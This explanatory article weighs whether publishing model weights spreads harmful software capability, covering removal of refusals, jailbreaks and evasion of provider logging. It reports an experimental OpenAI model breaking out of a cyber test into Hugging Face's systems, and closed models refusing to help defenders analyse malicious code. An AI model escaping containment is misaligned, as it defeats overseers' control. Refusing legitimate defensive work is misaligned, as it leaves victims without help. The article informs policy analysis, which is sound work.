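# Open-weight language models and the spread of dual-use software capability, compared with closed models

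## Open and closed models, and software that can be used for harm

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a service. Both kinds of model can now write and examine software well enough to do work that used to require a trained specialist, and much of that work is as useful for breaking into computers as for defending them. People disagree about whether publishing weights makes harmful software cheaper and more common, and by how much.

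### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A model's weights are numbers that the developer adjusts during training, using an enormous number of examples, until the outputs serve the developer's purpose. In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the consequences of publishing those weights. Other people can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), which takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on machines they choose, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential data to the developer. However, the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or stop them.

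News reports often call open-weight models "open source". Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, that this is imprecise shorthand because the developers usually hold back the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share all of it.

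Missing data and code limit misuse less than they limit science. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that a researcher needs both to reproduce a model, but someone who wants to repurpose it needs only the weights. They also doubt that licence terms hold anyone back, and cite allegations that Chinese military users had used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

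People who are allowed to run an open-weight model may not have the hardware to do so. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Using only some of the weights at each step reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next step may need different ones. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times what a gaming graphics card holds. The chip maker AMD published instructions for splitting them across its data-centre processors. Northflank, which rents out computing infrastructure, notes that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more data-centre processors for production use and has published no minimum.

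Few individuals own such machines, but they can rent them from a cloud company and load the weights there, or pay Moonshot or another host to run the model. A host can monitor its customers and refuse some, though a customer who dislikes one host's rules can take the same weights to another. A model's size therefore affects how much control anyone keeps over its use. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Such measures are harder to apply to small models, which are popular. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others.

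### What the developer can still do after release

Developers limit misuse of their models in two ways. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, so every copy includes the effects of that training. Deployment safeguards, such as monitoring, filters on requests and answers, account bans and withdrawal of the model, are separate from the weights and work only while the developer controls access to the model.

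| After release, can the developer... | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| refuse requests? | Yes, through refusal training and through filters on the service | Only through refusal training, which someone with the weights can often undo |
| monitor use? | Yes, because every request passes through the service | Only on the developer's own hosted version |
| ban users? | Yes, by closing their accounts | Only from the developer's own hosted version |
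| repair safeguards? | Yes, for all users at once | Only in a new version; old copies stay as they are |
| withdraw the model? | Yes | No; the developer can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies |

The losses in the right-hand column are permanent, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Closed models are less secure than the left-hand column suggests. Their users sometimes get past refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and NTIA noted that some have weakened safeguards by fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's own service. But when the developer of a closed model learns of a bypass, it can change the filters for everyone that same day.

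Governments have already forced the withdrawal of closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access returned at the start of July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. No order could have cut off access to a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

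Customers who had built products on Fable 5 would probably not see this as an advantage of closed models. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that they give users a dependable base which no provider can change or discontinue. This permanence worries security officials, but it is a reason for a hospital or a small software firm to choose an open-weight model. Open weights also allow safety research that needs direct access to the weights, and users pay only for computing.

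### The same request from a defender or an attacker

Dual-use software work means programming tasks that are useful to both defenders and attackers. One example is a flaw scanner, a program that examines software and lists its weak points. A company runs one on its own products to find what needs repair, but an intruder could use the same list to find a way in. Another example is an authorised penetration test, in which an organisation hires specialists to try to break into its network, within agreed limits, and report how far they got. Up to the report, much of the testers' work is the same as an attacker's, except that they have a contract with the organisation.

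A request to check software for flaws can have the same wording whether the sender wrote the software, maintains it for an employer or plans to attack someone who uses it. The request alone doesn't establish who owns the system, who gave permission or what will happen to the results, and the sender can lie about all three. Training a model to refuse such requests therefore turns away defenders along with attackers, while allowing them helps both. Closed-model developers can reduce this problem through trusted access, which means giving a model's most sensitive abilities only to users they have vetted. Developers that publish their model's weights can't restrict access in this way.

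A model's safeguards can shut out the victims of an attack in progress. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face's staff first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. The Hugging Face incident alone does not establish how often over-refusal hinders defenders.

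Easier programming also matters for how security products recognise harmful software. Many of these products rely partly on a list of fingerprints. When an analyst identifies a harmful program, the security company adds its fingerprint to the list, and every customer's machine then blocks that program. An afternoon's work by one analyst can protect millions of machines, as long as attackers keep using the same program. A variant is an altered version of a program that does the same job with different code. Its fingerprint may not be on the list, in which case the variant gets through until somebody catches and catalogues it too.

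If a programmer needs several days to make each variant, attackers will reuse old programs and defenders can keep the list of fingerprints up to date. When variants take almost no effort to make, an attacker can use a new one for every target, and adding its fingerprint to the list protects hardly anyone because no one else will encounter that exact program. Other defences are less affected. A security product that monitors what a program does, rather than what its code looks like, can still detect a variant because it does the same job as the original. Repairing a flaw stops every variant that relies on it. Easily made variants are therefore a serious problem mainly for organisations that depend on recognising known code and are slow to repair flaws.

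Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it before. Marginal risk is the expected harm if a model is released minus the expected harm if it is not, given the tools people already have. A related term, uplift, is how much a model improves what a single person can do, compared with that person's other means. A model that gives a beginner an entirely new ability may save an expert only a few hours.

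### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The argument over publishing weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. The risks cited in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) concerned text rather than software: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

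In May, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights and shared larger versions with partners who studied the risks, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full weights nine months after the first release. By then, partners had found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

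Some people have since taken that outcome as proof that the alarm was false, and others as a sign that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI leaned towards the second view. It expected misuse to become more likely as outputs grew more reliable, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Staged release depends on the developer controlling when each stage begins. Meta lost that control in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models it had offered to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the weights spread by torrent. No capable language model's weights had been copied so widely before. Because torrents pass copies directly between users' machines, Meta had no central server to shut down. Later that year, the French company Mistral chose to publish its model Mixtral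 8x7b by torrent.

Evidence of danger remained limited during these years, partly because, as NTIA noted in 2024, researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their findings provide a baseline, but researchers cannot measure in advance what the next release will add, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after it is out.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it gave to selected defenders and withheld from the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a few that the maintainers have since repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line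 of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points to precursors of this advance in the sophisticated cyber skills of models throughout 2025 and a marked jump with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even so, AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began in 2023. Earlier warnings about open weights were based on what a future model might do. Such a model now existed, and Anthropic wrote that it would not be long before capabilities like these "proliferate, potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". How long depends on the capability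 lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to find and repair flaws before others have the same tools without the safeguards.

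## The case that published weights spread harmful software

People who worry about open-weight models seldom point to one especially dangerous program. Their concern is that a model anyone can download makes harmful software cheap to produce and easy to vary, for users whom no company can watch or cut off. Executives at AI companies, security researchers and a United Nations institute have all argued along these lines. Put together, their reasoning has five premises:

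1. The best open-weight models are good enough at attacking software to matter.
2. Nobody can recall the weights.
3. Nobody except the user sees what a private copy does.
4. Users can adapt the model to their own ends, which includes removing its refusals.
5. Each further attempt, or each further variant, costs little.

If all five are true, publishing weights should lead to more attackers, more attacks and more varied tools than keeping the weights private would.

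The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have consistently been closed, and closed services have also become cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, cites OpenAI's price of $2.50 for GPT-5.4 to read a million tokens (words or parts of words), and $0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Open weights differ in the loss of control described in premises 2 to 4, so the case for treating them differently depends on how much developers of closed models achieve with the control they keep.

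### Copies that nobody can recall or watch

By the summer of 2026, government tests supported the premise about capability. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had found Moonshot's Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

Recall and adaptation are closely connected, because people share altered copies as freely as the originals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which someone has removed every safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.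 But once one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the result, everyone else needs only the incentive to use it. The report adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe under a provider's monitoring, so some of the harm from publishing weights could occur on closed services.

Security researcher Joshua Saxe gives the fullest account of why private use matters in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a June 2026 essay. Attackers who wanted to use the best closed models had to keep opening fake accounts and find wordings that got past refusals. Even when they succeeded, the provider kept logs, so if it discovered the attackers months later, it could show defenders their methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard may be watching any cell at any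 time. He thinks the risk of discovery put many attackers off using AI agents in the nine months before the essay.

In Saxe's view, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed that risk. A group can run it on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors "in a warehouse somewhere", and he expects a black market in hosted access to develop for those who can't. The hosts could still see their customers but would not want to report them.

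Saxe infers that logging held attackers back, but he does not measure how many stayed away, and they may have had other reasons. Running a model locally hides an attacker's work from the provider, but defenders can still see what happens on their own networks, whichever model the attacker uses. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin therefore overstates the effect when he says, in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that attackers with a local copy can work with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Defenders do lose any chance of a warning from the provider before an attack, and the provider's records after it. Alfonso De Gregorio (2025) adds in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that investigators will find it hard to trace an attack to a particular model, since the user can switch off identifying marks in its output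 and nobody else keeps a record of the work.

### What a fixed budget buys

AISI published prices in July 2026 that illustrate the cost premise. It had tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to measure how far a model gets through a multi-step attack. It allowed each model 100 million tokens per run. A run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column shows how many complete runs $10,000 would buy.

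| Model | Weights | Price of one run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | $85 | 117 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | 8,403 |

For the same money, someone who switches from Claude to V4-Pro gets about 71 times as many runs, while someone who switches to GLM-5.2 gets less than twice as many. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight models, but their prices differ by a factor of 39, so openness alone can't explain the saving.

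Attackers also have to pay for runs that fail. If each run has the same independent chance of reaching the attacker's goal, the average cost of a success is the price of a run divided by that chance. If Claude succeeded in half its runs, a success would cost $170. V4-Pro would still be cheaper if it succeeded once in 100 runs, at $119 per success, but not if it succeeded once in 200, at $238. In general, V4-Pro is cheaper per success only while its success rate is at least one seventy-first of Claude's. If an attack includes a step the model cannot do, paying for more runs will not help.

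The cheapest model, V4-Pro, also made the least progress on AISI's simulated corporate network. It fell short even of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier, while GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. Thousands of repeats might help a model that lost its way in a long plan, but they would do little for one that lacked the hacking skill for a particular step. AISI could not tell from the runs alone which of these problems had stopped the models.

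AISI's prices for short tasks avoid this difficulty because it compared models only on tasks that both solved every time, so the price of an attempt is also the price of a success. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a factor of about 45. So a cheap model saves the most money on work it can do reliably. AISI did not price variants, but if producing another variant of an existing program is work of that kind, the premise about variants is better supported than the premise about attempts on whole networks.

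All these prices are the developers' advertised rates for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere and warns that real computing costs may differ. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the costs and benefits of holding back weights, points out that the figures measure neither what an actual attack costs nor what a given actor would have to spend to obtain the capability. An attacker who pays DeepSeek's advertised price is also using DeepSeek's service, where DeepSeek can log the requests and close the account, so $1.19 is not the price of an unmonitored run.

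Running a private copy means paying for hardware and for people to maintain it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, lists computing, engineering, maintenance, evaluation and validation among the costs that replace a provider's fees. A cheap model that reports many nonexistent flaws can raise the total, because someone has to check every report. The paper recommends comparing the cost of the whole process for results of the same quality. But most of these costs hardly rise with use, so a group that has already paid for eight processors and an engineer spends little on its next attempt. Premise 5 therefore describes a busy criminal group much better than someone who wants to attack once.

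### More targets, and fewer familiar samples

The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company would probably notice the attack long before the 8,403rd attempt. An attacker who could make thousands of attempts cheaply would do better to spread them over thousands of victims, which is what worries defenders most.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain the economics with a simple formula. The value of an attack to a criminal who wants money is

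value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and preparing the attack.

Criminals have to pay to develop an attack before they earn anything from it, so they have preferred software with millions of users. Software with few users is usually less well protected, but Carlini and colleagues note that a program with 10,000 users, though cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, isn't a thousand times cheaper.

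In a hypothetical example, an attack earns $1 for each user of a program. Attacking a popular program with 10 million users costs $1 million and earns $10 million. Attacking a small program with 10,000 users costs $50,000 and earns only $10,000, so attackers leave it alone even if it is insecure. If a model cuts the cost of attacking the small program to $5,000, the attack makes a profit of $5,000. Similar attacks on other small programs also become profitable, without any new technique.

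The same reasoning applies to what criminals do with each victim. Carlini and colleagues distinguish deep attacks, which put great effort into one valuable target such as a bank, from wide attacks, which treat millions of people identically. Attackers have rarely studied ordinary people individually, because doing so takes too much time. If a model does the studying, an attack can be both wide and deep. Occasional errors matter little, because if a tenth of the attempts fail, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the value.

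Carlini and colleagues assumed in 2025 that models were worse than human experts at finding flaws and could not break into the most secure systems. Claude Mythos Preview has since made that assumption outdated, so the formula no longer applies only to small and neglected software. However, a closed model at the same price would change the formula's result in the same way as an open one, unless its developer caught and banned criminals often enough to raise their costs.

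Another worry is that open-weight models will help attackers produce many variants of their malware. De Gregorio lists variants that evade fingerprint-based detection among the main dangers of these models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raises a similar concern in its assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027. According to ISMS.online's summary of the assessment, attackers will experiment with automating rapid changes to their malware and infrastructure, and defenders without AI will find such threats harder to track. Investigators also use shared code to link attacks, so if one group sends every victim a different program, its break-ins may look like the work of many groups.

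The NCSC expects AI to raise the "volume and impact" of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of threat, ITPro reported. A hospital with a two-person security team has reason to fear this, since twice as many ordinary attacks could overwhelm the team as surely as one ingenious attack.

De Gregorio's direct evidence for what open-weight models can do is thin. It is mainly a test by MITRE, a US research organisation, in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about offensive techniques. He grants that such tests have limitations. A model can pick the right answer about malware without being able to write a variant that works.

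### Skilled groups and beginners

Warnings about open weights often conflate the prediction that beginners will become able to attack with the prediction that capable groups will attack more. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises risk assessments for routinely describing the attacker too vaguely, and proposes six attributes that they should state: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that compensates for the lack of one attribute may not help an attacker who also lacks the other five.

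The economic argument is about groups that are already capable. Carlini and colleagues have in mind criminals who run ransomware or large phishing campaigns and have the technical ability to use the best models, but are limited by money and working hours. Carlini and colleagues leave out nation-states, which they think already had all the resources they needed. Saxe's essay also deals mostly with an existing criminal economy, in which specialists sell one another malware, stolen passwords and access to networks. He argues that no single task holds this economy back, so he expects the gains to come from help with many tasks at once.

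According to the NCSC, only highly capable states will have the resources to build their own offensive models, and most other groups will almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open-source ones. The NCSC also judges that the release of capable open models "likely lowers the barrier" to building specialised tools, for defenders as well as attackers.

There is less evidence for claims about beginners. De Gregorio writes that people with basic technical knowledge will be able to carry out attacks otherwise beyond their reach, but a knowledge test can't show that, because it measures the model without the person. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware found in real use was not very good, and that the skill needed to increase scale massively with AI "has not caught up with the desire to do so". Beginners also don't have eight data-centre processors,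 so they will have to use somebody's service. If the service is legitimate, its operator can monitor and ban them. If it is one of the criminal services that Saxe expects, a skilled group must first have built it. Open weights may well reach beginners that way, but their attacks would then depend on what skilled groups choose to sell.

### How far the warnings go

In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls misuse of powerful models for cyber or biological attacks his secondary concern, after the danger that authoritarian governments build the strongest AI. He writes that open-weight models "potentially" carry a higher risk than closed ones because the developer loses control of them. He considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposes a ban and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

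Amodei also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. His argument is weaker for software, because a company can write a fix in days and send it to every customer over the internet, although many customers install it late.

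In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* pointed out that his link led to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Brockman thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, but his warning is about the months before they have used it to find and repair old flaws and to write safer code.

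Saxe uses the strongest language of the three and wants the fewest restrictions. Since attackers now have a good model that nobody can take back, he thinks it is a mistake to keep defenders from using better ones such as Mythos. He would accept some attackers reaching closed models, where the provider at least monitors use, if that allowed defenders to adopt AI faster. De Gregorio would restrict particular high-risk capabilities that tests have demonstrated and leave the rest of the model open.

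The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the matter as a proliferation problem. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025), which announced a research project, described the risks as relatively underexplored because discussion had centred on autonomous weapons reaching non-state groups. UNIDIR planned a case study on malicious uses of open-source language models. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published in November 2026, discusses the growing risks of proliferation among malicious non-state actors and policy that has not kept pace.

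Critics suspect some of these people of self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms from competitors. The companies' conduct only partly fits this suspicion. Days later OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Brockman's warning about GLM-5.3 came a few weeks after his company publicly defended the right to release such models. AISI, which sells no models, also describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a "persistent and irreversible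 risk of misuse".

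## The case that published weights add little harm

An irreversible release can still add little harm if attackers could already do most of what the model lets them do. Most defenders of open-weight models accept that criminals will use them, but ask what those criminals would have used otherwise.

### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that question into a method. They wanted people who warn about open weights to estimate the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse, and they set out six steps for doing so. Applied to cheap variants of harmful software, the steps look like this:

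1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here it is a criminal group that has a working program and wants a different variant for every victim.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. Criminals were already putting out altered programs in enormous numbers.
3. Describe the existing defences. Here these are mainly fingerprint lists, products that monitor behaviour, and repairs to flaws.
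4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Researchers would have to show that variants made with an open-weight model cost less, or escape detection more often, than variants made with older tools or a closed model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Organisations could rely less on fingerprints, and security companies can use models too. Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal was already using them to explain what suspicious files do.
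6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate depends on how fast the price of running models falls, and on whether small organisations buy products that monitor behaviour.

Step 4 is the hardest to settle. Counting new variants isn't enough, because a thousand variants do no harm if every security product catches them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The gaps did not make those studies wrong, but none of the six established an added risk on its own. Kapoor and colleagues then analyzed one cyber example, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at it with open models, attackers already had other tools for the job, and defenders could use the same models. They wrote that malware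 creation needs a separate analysis, so their low rating does not cover malware variants.

That judgement dates from February 2024 and is now out of date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model can build complete working attacks on software flaws without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite a US government assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These findings describe what the model can do and don't establish how much harm anyone has done with it.

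In their 2024 judgement, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. That assumption has weakened too. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine strong offensive capabilities to well-meaning users. The six steps are still a good way to organise the argument, but anyone who uses them today has to reassess each one using current evidence.

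### Variants before capable models

Defenders of open weights have their best evidence on malware variants. In April 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, AV-TEST, a German institute that tests security products, reported on its website that it registered over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs a day. People could not have written that many separate programs by hand, so most were almost certainly variants that criminals produced automatically. AV-TEST added that many samples were active only briefly and that few posed a lasting threat, as one would expect if criminals treated them as disposable.

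Lists of known malware fingerprints had trouble keeping up with new variants long before language models could program well, and security companies had already automated much of their sorting. If open-weight models doubled the daily number of variants, these companies would have more files to process but not a new kind of problem. Harm would grow mainly if the new variants were harder to detect, or if groups that could never make good variants before now could.

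The AV-TEST figure includes unwanted programs such as adware, and it doesn't separate variants from original work or measure how many samples reached a victim. It also can't show what AI has changed. The same page, AV-TEST's *Malware*, still gave the number as over 450,000 four years later, in March 2026. Probably nobody had updated the sentence, so the repeated figure doesn't prove that the trend was flat or that AI made no difference.

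### Other tools, equipment and the rest of the attack

Attackers have long had free software for finding flaws, some of it written for penetration testers, and many don't need even that. Semafor's *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares the new models to better lock cutters for bicycle thieves. Some bicycles have strong locks, but many have flimsy ones and a lot have none, so better cutters change less than one might think. The comparison works well for thieves who lack skill but less well for those who lack time, because a model that also searched for targets would lead to more thefts of unlocked bicycles too. As Carlini and colleagues argued, lack of time limits many criminal groups.

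Large models also need expensive equipment. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects in April 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion weights. He estimated that running a model that size would take roughly 100 Nvidia H100 processors and cost about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to treat these guesses as a reference for policy. He concluded that the best attackers would get better tools, but that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

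A week at that price costs $70,000, which rules out most beginners but not an established ransomware group. Attackers can also use a smaller model than Mythos if it is good enough. Saxe said running GLM-5.2 takes eight processors. Lambert's figures imply about $4 per processor per hour, so eight would cost around $800 a day at a similar rate. GLM-5.2 is weaker than Mythos, but attackers need less hardware whenever a developer fits the same ability into a smaller model.

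Someone with the equipment and a working exploit still has most of the work of an attack left to do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with such a page would still need to get victims to visit it and then make money from the files.

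As a hypothetical example, if writing code made up a fifth of the work in an attack, a model that did all of it would leave four-fifths of the work, and the same group could carry out 1.25 times as many attacks with the same effort. If the model could do four-fifths of the work, the group could carry out five times as many. The argument was therefore strongest when models could only write fragments of code, and it weakens as they take over more stages, as Kimi K3 already did in the government tests.

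Attackers can also misuse closed models. Suppose 100 criminal groups want a capable model, and 80 already use a closed one through false accounts. Publishing comparable weights would give access to the other 20 and free the 80 from the provider's monitoring. If only 10 groups had managed to misuse the closed model, publication would give access to 90 more. This part of the case therefore depends on how well closed services keep criminals out, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do so effectively.

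Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Lambert's observation that public information ties most documented attacks to closed models. This support is weaker than it appears, because providers can report only the misuse they log. Public reports would therefore feature closed models more often even if criminals used open models just as much.

### The open letter of July 2026

Many supporters of open weights also argue that openness makes software safer. The most prominent statement of this view is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July in which 25 companies and other organisations urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike were among the first to sign. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models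 comparable to those attackers use, and that a small number of closed models would be single points of failure. They also want protections to address demonstrated harms rather than presume that closed systems are safer.

The list of signatories grew quickly. On the day of publication, Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. A day later, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had joined. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects AI, but not Anthropic.

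Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia also benefits when no single AI company is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. He still thinks there are important arguments for openness, including a greater variety of models and less concentrated power. Both sides are self-interested, which is a reason to look at the arguments themselves.

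Only some of the arguments for publishing weights concern marginal risk. Privacy and competition are benefits to weigh against the added harm, but they don't reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no means of trading benefits against risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. They also say that open models may increase competition among companies that build on AI without reducing concentration among chip makers, where Nvidia leads.

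The claim about defenders does bear on marginal risk, because better defence would offset some of the added harm. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of capability that attackers can use, whereas closed models would leave it with a few wealthy organisations. In his newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited as a clear example the Hugging Face attack, in which closed models refused to help the investigators. It is a good example, but trusted access to a closed model would have met the same need. Open weights are most valuable to defenders whom no provider has vetted, such as volunteers who maintain widely used programs.

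Nobody who signed the letter estimated how much open-weight models help either side. Asking for demonstrated harm before any restriction is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but less so for published weights.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert made the boldest version of the case on 6 October 2026, when he wrote that "the world would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. As evidence, he said that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public sign that much had changed. He added that opponents of open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

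Lambert deserves credit for making a claim that events could contradict. However, a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Those defenders had almost five months to make repairs before GLM-5.3 came out. An open-weight release in April would have let attackers start on the same day as everyone else. If the head start did any good, the calm after GLM-5.3 is partly a result of keeping Mythos closed.

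A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, for victims to discover a break-in and for investigators to publish what they found.

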